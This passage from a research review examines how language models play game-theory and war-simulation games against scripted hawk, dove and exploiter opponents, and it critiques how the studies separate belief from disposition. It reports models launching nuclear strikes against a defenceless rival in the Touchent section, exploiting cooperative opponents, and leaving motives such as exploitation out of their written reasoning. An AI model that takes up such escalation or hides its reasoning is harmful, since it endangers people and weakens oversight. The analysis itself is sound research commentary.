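Affonso also ran four scripts in Chicken and three in the assurance game, but does not report the results for each script. 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, which measures how often a model chooses the aggressive move in Chicken. Such low averages suggest that most models gave way to most opponents. They do not show whether the few aggressive moves were made against doves, where they would earn more, or against hawks, where they would cause a crash.

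Mammadli and colleagues found much more aggression in some models. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B chose the aggressive move in 96 percent of its Chicken games, while the 3B and 30B versions never chose it. These games lasted one round and gave the model no record of its opponent, so the difference must come from the models' initial preferences or expectations. It also shows that a model's size and family are poor predictors of how willing it is to escalate.

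### Small models against extortion and generosity

Jung and colleagues used opponents whose strategies are harder to work out. They tested five small open-weight models against the two extortionate and two generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had written for their students. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program and was told how long the game would last. Three were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the other two had ordinary instruction training.

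The table gives the paper's two measures in percentage points: the difference between the model's cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones, and the fall in the model's cooperation after the opponent exploited it.

| Model | Kind | Generous minus extortionate | Fall after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
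| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

The students' difference between the programs was 34 points, about the same as the DeepSeek model's and smaller than Qwen3's. The games differed, though, because the students played 60 rounds and did not know when the game would end. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their opponents and instruction-tuned models do not. Olmo does not fit that division, and with only five models, the difference between the groups comes largely from Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

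Cooperating on every move except the last scores the most points against all four programs, even though Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and open to exploitation. Cooperating throughout averages 1.91 points a round even against strong extortion, while the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection with the extortionate programs, which gives 1 point a round. A high score for telling the programs apart is therefore evidence that a model responds to its opponent, but it doesn't reliably show that the response gains it points.

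Jung and colleagues added one sentence to Qwen3's prompt, reminding it that the best choice for one round might not give the highest total over the whole game. This raised the difference in Qwen3's cooperation between generous and extortionate programs from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it now kept cooperating with the generous ones. Its reaction to being exploited hardly changed, falling from 93 to 91 points.

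The same reminder had almost no effect on Llama, whose difference went from −12 to −10. The paper's summary table puts the new Qwen3 score next to the average of 29 for all three reasoning models, which makes the improvement look almost twice as large as it was.

Llama and Gemma made little or no distinction between the programs over 30 rounds of live play, but they did respond to a fixed history that labelled the opponent for them. In the one-round test with a stranger's record and public score, the instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the reasoning models 53 percentage points more often.

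### Changes between model generations

Affonso's study, which included successive models from the same developers, provides the most direct evidence of change over time. The last column gives the difference between the two conditional rates, in percentage points. Because the frontier models faced only scripts, rows are best compared within the same line of models.

| Line | Model | Overall cooperation | Difference by opponent's last move |
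|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 48.9 |
| | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 57.3 |
| | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 7.7 |
| OpenAI, frontier | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 70.7 |
| | GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 32.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 60.0 |
| Google, small | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 6.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 42.9 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.3 |
| Google, frontier | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 74.7 |
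| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.4 |
| Anthropic, frontier | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 86.3 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 88.3 |

For every frontier model except GPT-5.3, eight of the nine, the opponent's last move changed the rate of cooperation by 60 to 88 percentage points. Some of the scripts copy the model's own moves, which can inflate these figures, but that is unlikely to account for differences this large. Among the smaller models, the change ranged from −8 points for Llama 3.3 to 83 for Gemini 3 Flash.

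Successive models show no common trend. Google's Flash models went from ignoring the opponent to responding strongly, while OpenAI's Mini models changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3 were both less cooperative than an earlier frontier model from the same developer, and GPT-5.4 reversed most of GPT-5.3's decline in cooperation. The developers have since released newer models, and these results give little basis for predicting how the newer models would treat a hawk or a dove.

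A model's overall cooperation rate is also a poor measure of how it responds to its opponent. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini but distinguished more sharply between friendly and hostile moves.

Affonso exaggerates how much escalation rose as cooperation declined in OpenAI's models. Defection rose from about 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 94 percent with GPT-5 Mini, slightly less than double, but Affonso warns that a company making this switch would find that the new model "defects 33 times more frequently". Cooperation did fall 33-fold, from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller kind of model, but even there defection only doubled.

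Two models appear in both of the larger studies, so we can see how much the set-up matters when the model stays the same. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88 percent of its moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, and on 50 percent in Affonso's games. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 85 and 29 percent. GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative of the two in both studies.

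But Affonso's games had a known last round and neutral labels, were not all prisoner's dilemmas, and often had another model as the opponent. Together these differences lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation by 57 points, more than any change between consecutive model generations in the table.

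## Whether models recognise the opponent and act on what they recognise

A script controls which moves a model sees but not how the model interprets them. To respond sensibly, the model has to read the record of moves, infer what kind of opponent produced it, predict that opponent's next move and choose an action that suits the prediction. A mistake at any of these steps can lead the model to attack a dove, and the experimenter can't tell from the count of attacks which step went wrong.

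| Step | How it can fail against a dove | How an experimenter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the moves | The model mistakes its own attacks for the dove's | Ask what each side did in each round |
| Inferring the type | The model takes a run of peaceful moves for a trap | Ask which of several rules the opponent follows |
| Predicting the next move | The model recognises a dove but still expects an attack | Ask for the probability of an attack |
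| Choosing an action | The model expects restraint and attacks | Compare the action with the forecast |

Only a failure to act on what the model has correctly recognised can be evidence of its disposition. For example, a model that mistakes a dove for a hawk in an assurance game and attacks it is choosing the best response to the opponent it believes it faces.

### GPT-4 and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; extended version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tried to separate what GPT-4 understood about its opponent from how GPT-4 played. GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing first. The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 and lasted ten rounds, a length stated in the prompt. GPT-4 played against a hawk, a dove, and a script that defected in the first round and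 cooperated in the other nine.

GPT-4 cooperated with the dove in all ten rounds and defected against the hawk in nine, an opponent effect of 90 points. It also defected nine times against the script that had defected once, as many as against the hawk, even though by the last round that script had cooperated eight times in a row while GPT-4 defected.

Akata and colleagues call this behaviour unforgiving, but GPT-4 scored 90 points with it against this script and would have scored only 72 if it had gone back to cooperating in the second round. To check whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response and earns 95 points. A mistaken belief about the opponent could not explain the defections in that version.

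GPT-4 cooperated with the dove even in the last round, when defecting would have gained it two points at no risk, so greed does not fully explain its play. When the prompt did not describe the opponent, GPT-4's play against all three scripts fits a habit of cooperating until the other side defects.

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it went back to cooperating in the third round. The script's moves were the same as before, so the sentence about mistakes must have changed how GPT-4 responded to them. It may have led GPT-4 to treat the defection as an accident, or it may have worked as a hint that forgiveness was the right answer.

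GPT-4 is several generations old, but many of the newer models in Affonso's study also rarely cooperated right after a defection. His figures do not show how long they stayed hostile. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared the play of more recent models with known strategies. In one condition, a generous partner of unknown reputation expressed competitive emotions, and grim trigger best matched the play of GPT-5.2 but not that of the other two reasoning models.

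### Knowing the next move without using it

Akata and colleagues found a clearer gap between prediction and action in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players earn points only by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. GPT-4 earned 10 points when both chose its favourite and 7 when both chose the other option. The script alternated between the two, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the players matched in five of ten rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points, compared with the 85 it would have earned by alternating with the script.

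When the researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, or from the third when they showed it the same game as an outside observer. GPT-4 could recognise the pattern but did not use it to choose its own moves. When the researchers made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in the sixth round in the 2023 experiment and in the fifth in the published version. In the published version, it matched the script in eight of ten rounds. Those eight rounds are worth 71 points under the game's payoffs.

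The same instruction had some effect in games with people. Each of 195 participants played both games against either ordinary GPT-4 or a version told to predict the other player's move first. Predicting first led to more matching choices in the Battle of the Sexes and slightly more mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although people's scores in that game hardly changed.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same gap in three newer models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played games with random payoffs against opponents that chose action A with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate that probability from the language model's internal activity just before it answered. In about 95 percent of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would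 have earned more than the language model's actual play.

A probe shows what information is available inside a model, but the model may not use it. For this quantity, a predictor trained on the raw record of moves did almost as well as the probe. But Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models to state their estimates, and the models would have earned more by acting on those too.

Part of the problem was that Llama favoured the letter A. When the best move was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but the probability was much lower when it was labelled B. An experimenter who always labelled the attack A could mistake this preference for hostility. The gap between stated belief and action largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

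### When the opponent changes its rule

The models in that study also became worse at updating their estimates as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's internal estimate with the change that Bayes' theorem required. By the tenth round, the correlation between the two was less than half its initial value, and the later changes were too small. A model with this weakness would respond slowly to an opponent that turned hostile late in a game.

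*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested how models respond when the opponent's script changes mid-game. The scripts came from a collection of 240 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. When the opponent switched from a cooperative script to a hawkish one, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20 percent and then slowly recovered.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the models compared with people. The abstract says they rivalled or surpassed human adaptability, while the introduction says they were slower than people and gives a figure of 24.5 rounds in an unclear sentence. In the results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to recover after a switch and people took 5.4. The discussion of the results agrees with the table, so the best model was probably faster than people. However, only ten people took part, and the paper does not name the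 model.

Other figures in the table are also doubtful. The discussion credits people with more cooperation after the switch, but the table gives them 62.3 percent and the model 66.8 percent. Against opponents that never changed, the model cooperated on 81.4 percent of its moves and had a payoff of 4.25. If that is an average per round, it is impossible with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the most such a player could average is

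0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37.

The measure of speed is also a problem, since it counts the rounds a player takes to "recover". A player that soon goes back to cooperating with a hawk has recovered its old behaviour but adapted badly. The experiment is reasonable evidence that models react to a change of rule, but not that they react faster than people.

### People and models against two simple bots

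Rock-paper-scissors is a cleaner test of recognition because it has no peaceful option, so a player that fails to exploit a predictable opponent can't be holding back out of generosity. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play 50-round games against two bots and compared their results with people's. The models were told in the prompt that their opponent was a computer algorithm.

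The "upgrading" bot's rule was to repeat a winning move and, after a loss, to switch to the move that beats its last one, for example from rock to paper. The "downgrading" bot's rule was to repeat a losing move and, after a win, to switch to the move that its last one beats, for example from paper to rock. Both bots followed their rules 80 percent of the time and chose at random after a tie.

| Players | Wins minus losses against the upgrading bot | Wins minus losses against the downgrading bot |
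|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Models | +4.5 | −6.4 |

People adapted their play to the bot. They repeated their winning moves much more often against the downgrading bot, which was the right response because that bot tended to repeat its losing moves. The models adapted their play very little. After a loss, many of them switched to the move that their previous move would have beaten, often more than 60 percent of the time.

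This habit is enough to explain why the models beat one bot and lost to the other. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper and then plays scissors. The upgrading bot will probably repeat paper and lose, while the downgrading bot will probably switch to rock and win. The models' success against the upgrading bot is therefore not evidence that they recognised its rule.

Individual models also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 wins behind the downgrading bot, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished slightly ahead of it and was the only model to beat both bots. Each model played each bot only three times, and all six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

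### Telling the model who it faces

An experimenter can describe the opponent in the prompt so that the model does not have to infer its strategy. If the model attacks a dove that it has to identify from its moves but spares one that the prompt describes truthfully, it attacked the first because it failed to recognise it. If it attacks both, the attacks have another cause.

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) appear to compare how models play when they know the opponent's personality and when they do not. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large either a "cooperative" or a "selfish" personality and had copies of the same model play ten-round games in five languages. The results section describes both conditions and mentions, for example, that outcomes for Mistral Large varied less when personalities were known.

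But according to the description of the set-up, agents were never aware of the opponent's personality. The number of games supports this, since Buscemi and colleagues report 18 different games per model. Three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three pairings of personalities and two conditions for knowledge of the game's length already make 18 games, without also varying whether agents knew the opponent's personality. The published comparison may actually be between games of known and unknown length.

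Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the opponents were also models. A model given a selfish personality can still cooperate, so calling it selfish only roughly describes how it will play. A scripted opponent can be described exactly, as when GPT-4 was told that its opponent would defect only once.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proposes a related test for repeated games. The prompt describes a particular cooperative plan and gives the model favourable beliefs about the other player, and the experimenter checks whether the model carries out the plan. A model that fails has a problem other than recognising its opponent, but one that succeeds may only be following instructions, since the prompt also tells it which plan to aim for.

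### Asking for a forecast and scoring it

The most direct way to measure belief is to ask the model, before each move, how likely the opponent is to attack. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with an attack counted as 1 and restraint as 0. If the model forecasts an attack with probability f and the opponent's true probability of attacking is q, the average score is:

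(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the model's error, and the second is luck, which no forecaster could avoid. If a random opponent attacks 30 percent of the time, a forecast of 40 percent has an error of 0.01, and luck adds 0.21, for an average score of 0.22. Over ten rounds, luck could easily hide the difference between a good forecaster and a bad one. With a scripted opponent, the experimenter knows q and can calculate the error alone, which isn't possible when the opponent is another language model with an unknown rule.

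The model does not know the opponent's rule at the start, so a wrong forecast in the first round does not show poor reasoning. It is fairer to compare the model's forecasts with those that Bayes' theorem would give from the same moves. The experimenter should also check whether the model does better than a constant guess. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), four models based on Qwen received the same six ten-round histories, and each reported its beliefs 60 times. All four had larger errors than a constant guess, even though extra training had improved some of the results.

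Asking for a forecast can also change how the model plays, as it did with GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. Experiments with people have a similar problem. *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026) asks participants for both their strategies and their beliefs, and acknowledges that having to state a whole strategy may change how they play. With a model, the experimenter can avoid this by asking for the forecast in a copy of the prompt and leaving the answer out of the real game.

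Researchers can also try to infer beliefs from a player's moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares several learning rules with the choices of people and models. One rule assumes players ignore the opponent and learn only from their own past actions and rewards. Another, called fictitious play, assumes they estimate the opponent's next move from its past moves and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Inferring beliefs from moves is less useful for separating disposition from belief, because it treats the action as evidence of the belief. In an assurance game, fictitious play would explain an attack by a fear of being attacked, even if the attacker expected peace.

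### One model's belief, sentence by sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* measured both what a model believed about its opponent and which move it intended to make. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripts. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers interrupted a copy and asked it, in multiple-choice form, which of the five scripts it faced and whether it would cooperate or defect. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end. The last two columns give the average probability of choosing the best move.

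| Script | Identified correctly before reasoning | Identified correctly after reasoning | Best move before reasoning | Best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.7% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 83.3% |
| Hawk | 90.6% | 96.0% | 34.2% | 93.6% |
| Random opponent | 0.0% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 86.8% |
| Grim trigger | 9.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% | 87.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

By the end of its reasoning, the model had usually identified its opponent as a harmless dove and attacked it by defecting, which was the best move. In the first ten rounds, it gave an average probability of 65 percent to its opponent being a dove and 60 percent to its own defection. In the last ten, these averages were 100 and 98 percent. Because the model attacked more as it gave the dove a higher probability, its attacks look more like exploitation than fear. The prompt had asked for the action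 that best served its long-run interest.

The model also defected often against tit-for-tat, but for a different reason. As mutual defections filled the record, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as a hawk, and its average probability of defecting rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 73 percent in the last ten. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where its final identification was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, its reasoning confidently identified the opponent as tit-for-tat for about 17 sentences, then returned to an old defection in the record and rejected that answer.

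Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection tit-for-tat's record is identical to a hawk's.

A good action is poor evidence that the model has recognised its opponent. The model identified the random opponent only slightly more often than it would have by guessing among five options, but it still chose the best move most of the time because defection is the best response to any random opponent in this game.

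### How far to trust written reasoning

Many studies of conflict games quote a model's written reasoning as evidence of its motives. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports that the model's belief about the dove typically settled 40 percent of the way through the reasoning, while its choice of action settled only near the end. Changes in belief also tended to come before changes in action. Deleting some individual sentences clearly changed what the model was likely to write later, so at least part of the text affected the result. These findings differ from earlier research on reasoning models, which suggested that they often settle on an answer early and that the text after that point has little effect.

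The models' written reasoning was also incomplete. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's internal activity which words it is inclined to produce. In 73.9 percent of rounds, words such as "exploit" and "exploited" were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the written reasoning. For words about punishment and retaliation, the figure was 70.6 percent. A model that never mentions being exploited may therefore still be processing something related to it.

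These readings do not show whether the motive is greed or fear, because the same group of words covers both exploiting and being exploited. These words were more common against the dove and the random opponent than against the hawk, which would fit either motive. The researchers did not test whether removing these concepts from the model's internal activity would change its choices.

Stated beliefs are also imperfect evidence, since Sobotka and colleagues found that in four of five tasks the models' stated estimates were less accurate than those the probes recovered. But an experimenter can check a stated forecast against the script's rule, and can't check a stated motive that way.

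### Disposition and mistaken belief

Forecasts can distinguish between two models that attack equally often. Suppose Model C and Model D each make 500 moves against a dove in an assurance game with payoffs of R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Attacking is better only if the chance of being attacked is above one third, so a forecast below that counts as expecting restraint.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
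|---|---|---|
| Moves on which it expected restraint | 450 | 90 |
| Attacks on those moves | 360 (80%) | 10 (11%) |
| Moves on which it expected an attack | 50 | 410 |
| Attacks on those moves | 40 (80%) | 390 (95%) |
| Attacks on all moves | 80% | 80% |

The percentages in the second and fourth rows are the exploitation and defence ratios that Keiffer and Deutsch calculated for people. Model D attacks mainly because it keeps predicting an attack that never comes. If the prompt truthfully stated that the opponent could not attack, Model D should stop attacking.

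Model C usually predicts correctly that the dove won't attack, but it attacks anyway, at the same rate as when it predicts an attack. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could be attacking for a higher payoff, but in this game it loses a point each time it attacks the dove. It might still be failing to use its forecast, as GPT-4 did, or choosing the attack because of its label. If Model C still attacks when it has to forecast before each move, when the labels are swapped, and when the prompt rules out an attack by the opponent, the best explanation is a disposition to attack.

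## Evidence from war and crisis scenarios

No published study appears to have compared how language models behave in a crisis simulation against coded hawk, dove and tit-for-tat opponents. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from simulations in which the experimenter wrote the opponent's past moves, described its intentions or gave it a persona, and from simulations in which another model played the opponent freely.

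Some researchers wrote suitable scripts but did not let models play against them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies a race to develop AI, in which each player repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a faster, unsafe one. Its four scripts are always safe (dove), always unsafe (hawk), copying the opponent after a safe opening (tit-for-tat), and copying the opponent after an unsafe opening (suspicious tit-for-tat). The scripts serve only as a theoretical benchmark, and the models play copies of themselves. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players develop industry and armies and can seize their neighbours' industry. They ran it with rule-based agents that had fixed preferences about attacking, and separately with language models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* gave regional actors such as Iran and Yemen predefined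 actions, but it compares models with people, not hostile versions of those actors with peaceful ones.

### A fixed history and a defenceless opponent

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, controlled the opponent most tightly, by scripting every move the model saw. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch), with conventional military operations at levels 6 to 8. The first nine rounds are a fixed history of escalation that ends with Alpha arming its nuclear weapons. The model then advises Alpha on the tenth and last round. Beta has no nuclear weapons, and a launch by Alpha destroys Beta and wins the game immediately. The prompt tells the model that Alpha's leaders expect it to win, and does not mention civilians or ethics.

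In the losing position, Alpha controlled 10 percent of the resource and Beta 55 percent. In the winning position, these shares were reversed, and Alpha would have won without a launch. In the level position, each had 30 percent. The table shows how often each model launched, with a nominal 30 runs per condition. The last column is for the same prompt in Japanese.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, in Japanese |
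|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

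Beta could not retaliate and the game was about to end, so fear of attack cannot explain these launches. In the winning position, fear of losing should not have mattered either, although Claude Sonnet sometimes wrote that a launch would remove the remaining uncertainty.

However, the launches are not clear evidence of hostility, because a launch guaranteed the victory that the prompt demanded and so was always the best response. GPT-5.2 did what any player trying to win would have done, just as a maximiser attacks a dove in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus's restraint is more informative. It usually launched when that was the only way to win, but never when the sides were level, even though a launch would have guaranteed victory there too, so something other than the stated goal must have held it back. Claude Haiku's behaviour is harder to explain, since it launched more often when the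 sides were level than when it was losing.

Claude Sonnet launched in 12 of 30 runs (40 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 58 percent. This rate also depended heavily on wording unrelated to its opponent, Beta, whose record was identical each time. The launch rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent added an instruction to do all the reasoning in English, and was 37 percent when the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese.

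Sonnet's written reasoning may help explain the difference. In the original English runs from the winning position, Sonnet launched once in the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and 11 times in the other 17. Touchent does not claim that the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

Touchent never varied Beta's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the same models would have launched less often against a Beta that had passed in every round. The history also included Alpha's decision to arm, so a model might have launched partly to be consistent with a move it had not chosen.

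*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also tested three of these models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 76 escalation scenarios offer five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. All eight models tested chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of their responses, but these three launched in at least 53 percent of runs in every English condition of Touchent's game. Touchent's prompt required victory, ruled out retaliation and presented the decision as a move in a board game. In the benchmark, models advise a real state in a scenario with no correct answer. The launch rate from either test is therefore a poor guide to how willing a model is to use nuclear weapons in general.

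The benchmark also tested whether greater danger would change the models' choices. The researchers added a sentence saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival, then another suggesting a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of responses choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models. Either the stated danger or the suggestion of a strike could explain the increases, because the researchers tested the two sentences only together.

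Which state the models advised mattered more. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. They may have been imitating each state's expected behavior, since a quarter of the reviewed responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark varied the state being advised but not its opponent.

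### An adversary described as hostile or cautious

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came closer to comparing a hawkish opponent with a dovish one. Their two-move wargame concerns a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They ran it with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in separate games. In the first move, the players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has malfunctioned and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. The players must respond to China, which is randomly assigned to seek either escalation or the status quo.

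The players' first move did not affect the second briefing, so a model could not have provoked the hostile version of China. China's posture significantly affected the choices of the human teams and all three models. The weapon's accuracy affected neither people nor models, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5. These results are good evidence that a model's choices in a crisis can depend on what it is told about its adversary's intentions.

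The result is weaker evidence about escalation. A significant effect means that the models chose different actions, but the options included diplomacy, intelligence gathering and economic sanctions as well as military force. A model could therefore respond differently to a hostile China without using more force. The models also learned China's intentions from the briefing, so the experiment did not test whether they could infer them from China's moves.

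By contrast, the models hardly reacted to descriptions of the players they were simulating. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference even when they described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Before choosing, each model wrote a discussion among six team members, which Lamparth and colleagues criticize for its "farcical harmony". A pacifist who agrees with everyone else will not change the team's decision, so the result does not show that the models had a disposition that no description could change.

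The president's instructions had a clearer effect, though not always the expected one. The president told the team to protect American service members first, then to limit damage to the carrier group, and lastly to avoid escalation. When the briefing included these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". An instruction to avoid escalation may have little effect when it ranks below one to protect one's own forces.

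In the main comparison, the simulated teams chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. This rule resembles tit-for-tat because a team following it holds back until the other side attacks. But the second briefing did not depend on the teams' choices, so the game could not show whether a model would follow the rule it had chosen.

Some tests measure a model's beliefs about an adversary but not how the model would respond. In one task in *WGSR-Bench* (2025), for example, models receive an opponent's preferences about risk and reward and must pick its most plausible next action. In another, they must infer those preferences. A model that does well on these tasks can predict an attack, but it might still attack a peaceful opponent.

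### An exploiter among cooperative agents

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to putting a coded aggressor in a war game. It adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. The first player to hold 18 centres wins the ordinary game, but the adapted version has no outright winner and ends after a fixed number of years. Each year, a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Disarming therefore earns a player points but makes it easier for others to take its centres.

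Mukobi and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and other models of the time play the game, then replaced one or two of the players with exploiters. An exploiter followed a rule with three stages:

1. It started as an ordinary GPT-4 agent.
2. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it switched to a program that had learned ordinary Diplomacy through reinforcement learning. This program seized centres from its disarmed neighbours.
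3. When an exploiter held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to GPT-4, disarmed and collected points.

The exploiters were only partly scripted, because a fixed rule decided when they changed their behaviour but GPT-4 and the trained program chose their moves. The researchers had first tried just prompting a language model to exploit the other agents, but this was much less effective.

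A single exploiter could take advantage of the other players. Mukobi and colleagues measured the gain by subtracting a player's average score in self-play from its score as an exploiter. When there were two exploiters, the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did, because the two had to share the captured territory.

The model agents often failed to defend themselves against likely attacks. They kept disarming next to openly aggressive neighbours and did not organise a joint response. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous" because they still attributed peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks had begun. The agents failed at least partly because they mistook aggressors for peaceful neighbours, the opposite of a frightened model's mistake. Their written reasoning does not show whether they would have fought back if they had recognised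 the threat.

An exploiter's score also does not measure how much its neighbours escalated, because it gains points whether they surrender or fight back badly. The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals are too narrow.

They also wrote a policy that took an agreed share of neutral centres and then disbanded all its units, much as a coded dove would. But it played only against copies of itself, to show the highest score that cooperation could achieve. Comparing how the models behaved next to this policy with how they behaved next to an exploiter would have been close to the missing experiment.

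As with League and Dawson, the objective affected how agents played Diplomacy. Language-model agents captured far more centres from each other in the ordinary game than in Welfare Diplomacy. The two games had similar boards and allowed similar military moves, but in the ordinary game a player could win only by taking territory from the others.

An opponent's strength may matter as much as its intentions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests language models on ordinary Diplomacy with negotiation, reports that Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weaker models and was much more restrained against stronger ones. The paper suggests that Kimi-K2 modelled its opponents in a sophisticated way. Kimi-K2 may also have had fewer chances to attack, since strong players leave fewer positions undefended. The opponents were other models, so they could have differed in hostility as well as skill.

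Bhandary and colleagues found that model agents attacked more when they could see their neighbours' status. In their game, an attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military units than the target, so agents could use this information to identify neighbours that were safe to attack. A dove in a war game does not attack, but it may also be too weak to resist, so experimenters should treat these as separate properties. In a matrix game, the dove's military weakness cannot influence the other player because neither side has an army.

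### Hawks and doves created by a prompt

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, used prompts to make both players hawkish or dovish. The players lead two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both want the same province. A dovish leader aims to avoid war "at all costs", while a hawkish leader puts sovereignty or national unity first, "even if it requires starting a war". Each leader writes a plan for the next year, and a language model acting as moderator combines the two plans into an account of what happened.

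| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

Conflict became more common with more hawks, but the leaders were not reacting to each other. Every game lasted one move, and each leader wrote its plan without seeing the other's. A dovish Azuristan's plan therefore could not depend on whether Crimsonia was a hawk or a dove, so the increase from 1 to 4 conflicts must come from Crimsonia's plan, the moderator's account or chance. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time.

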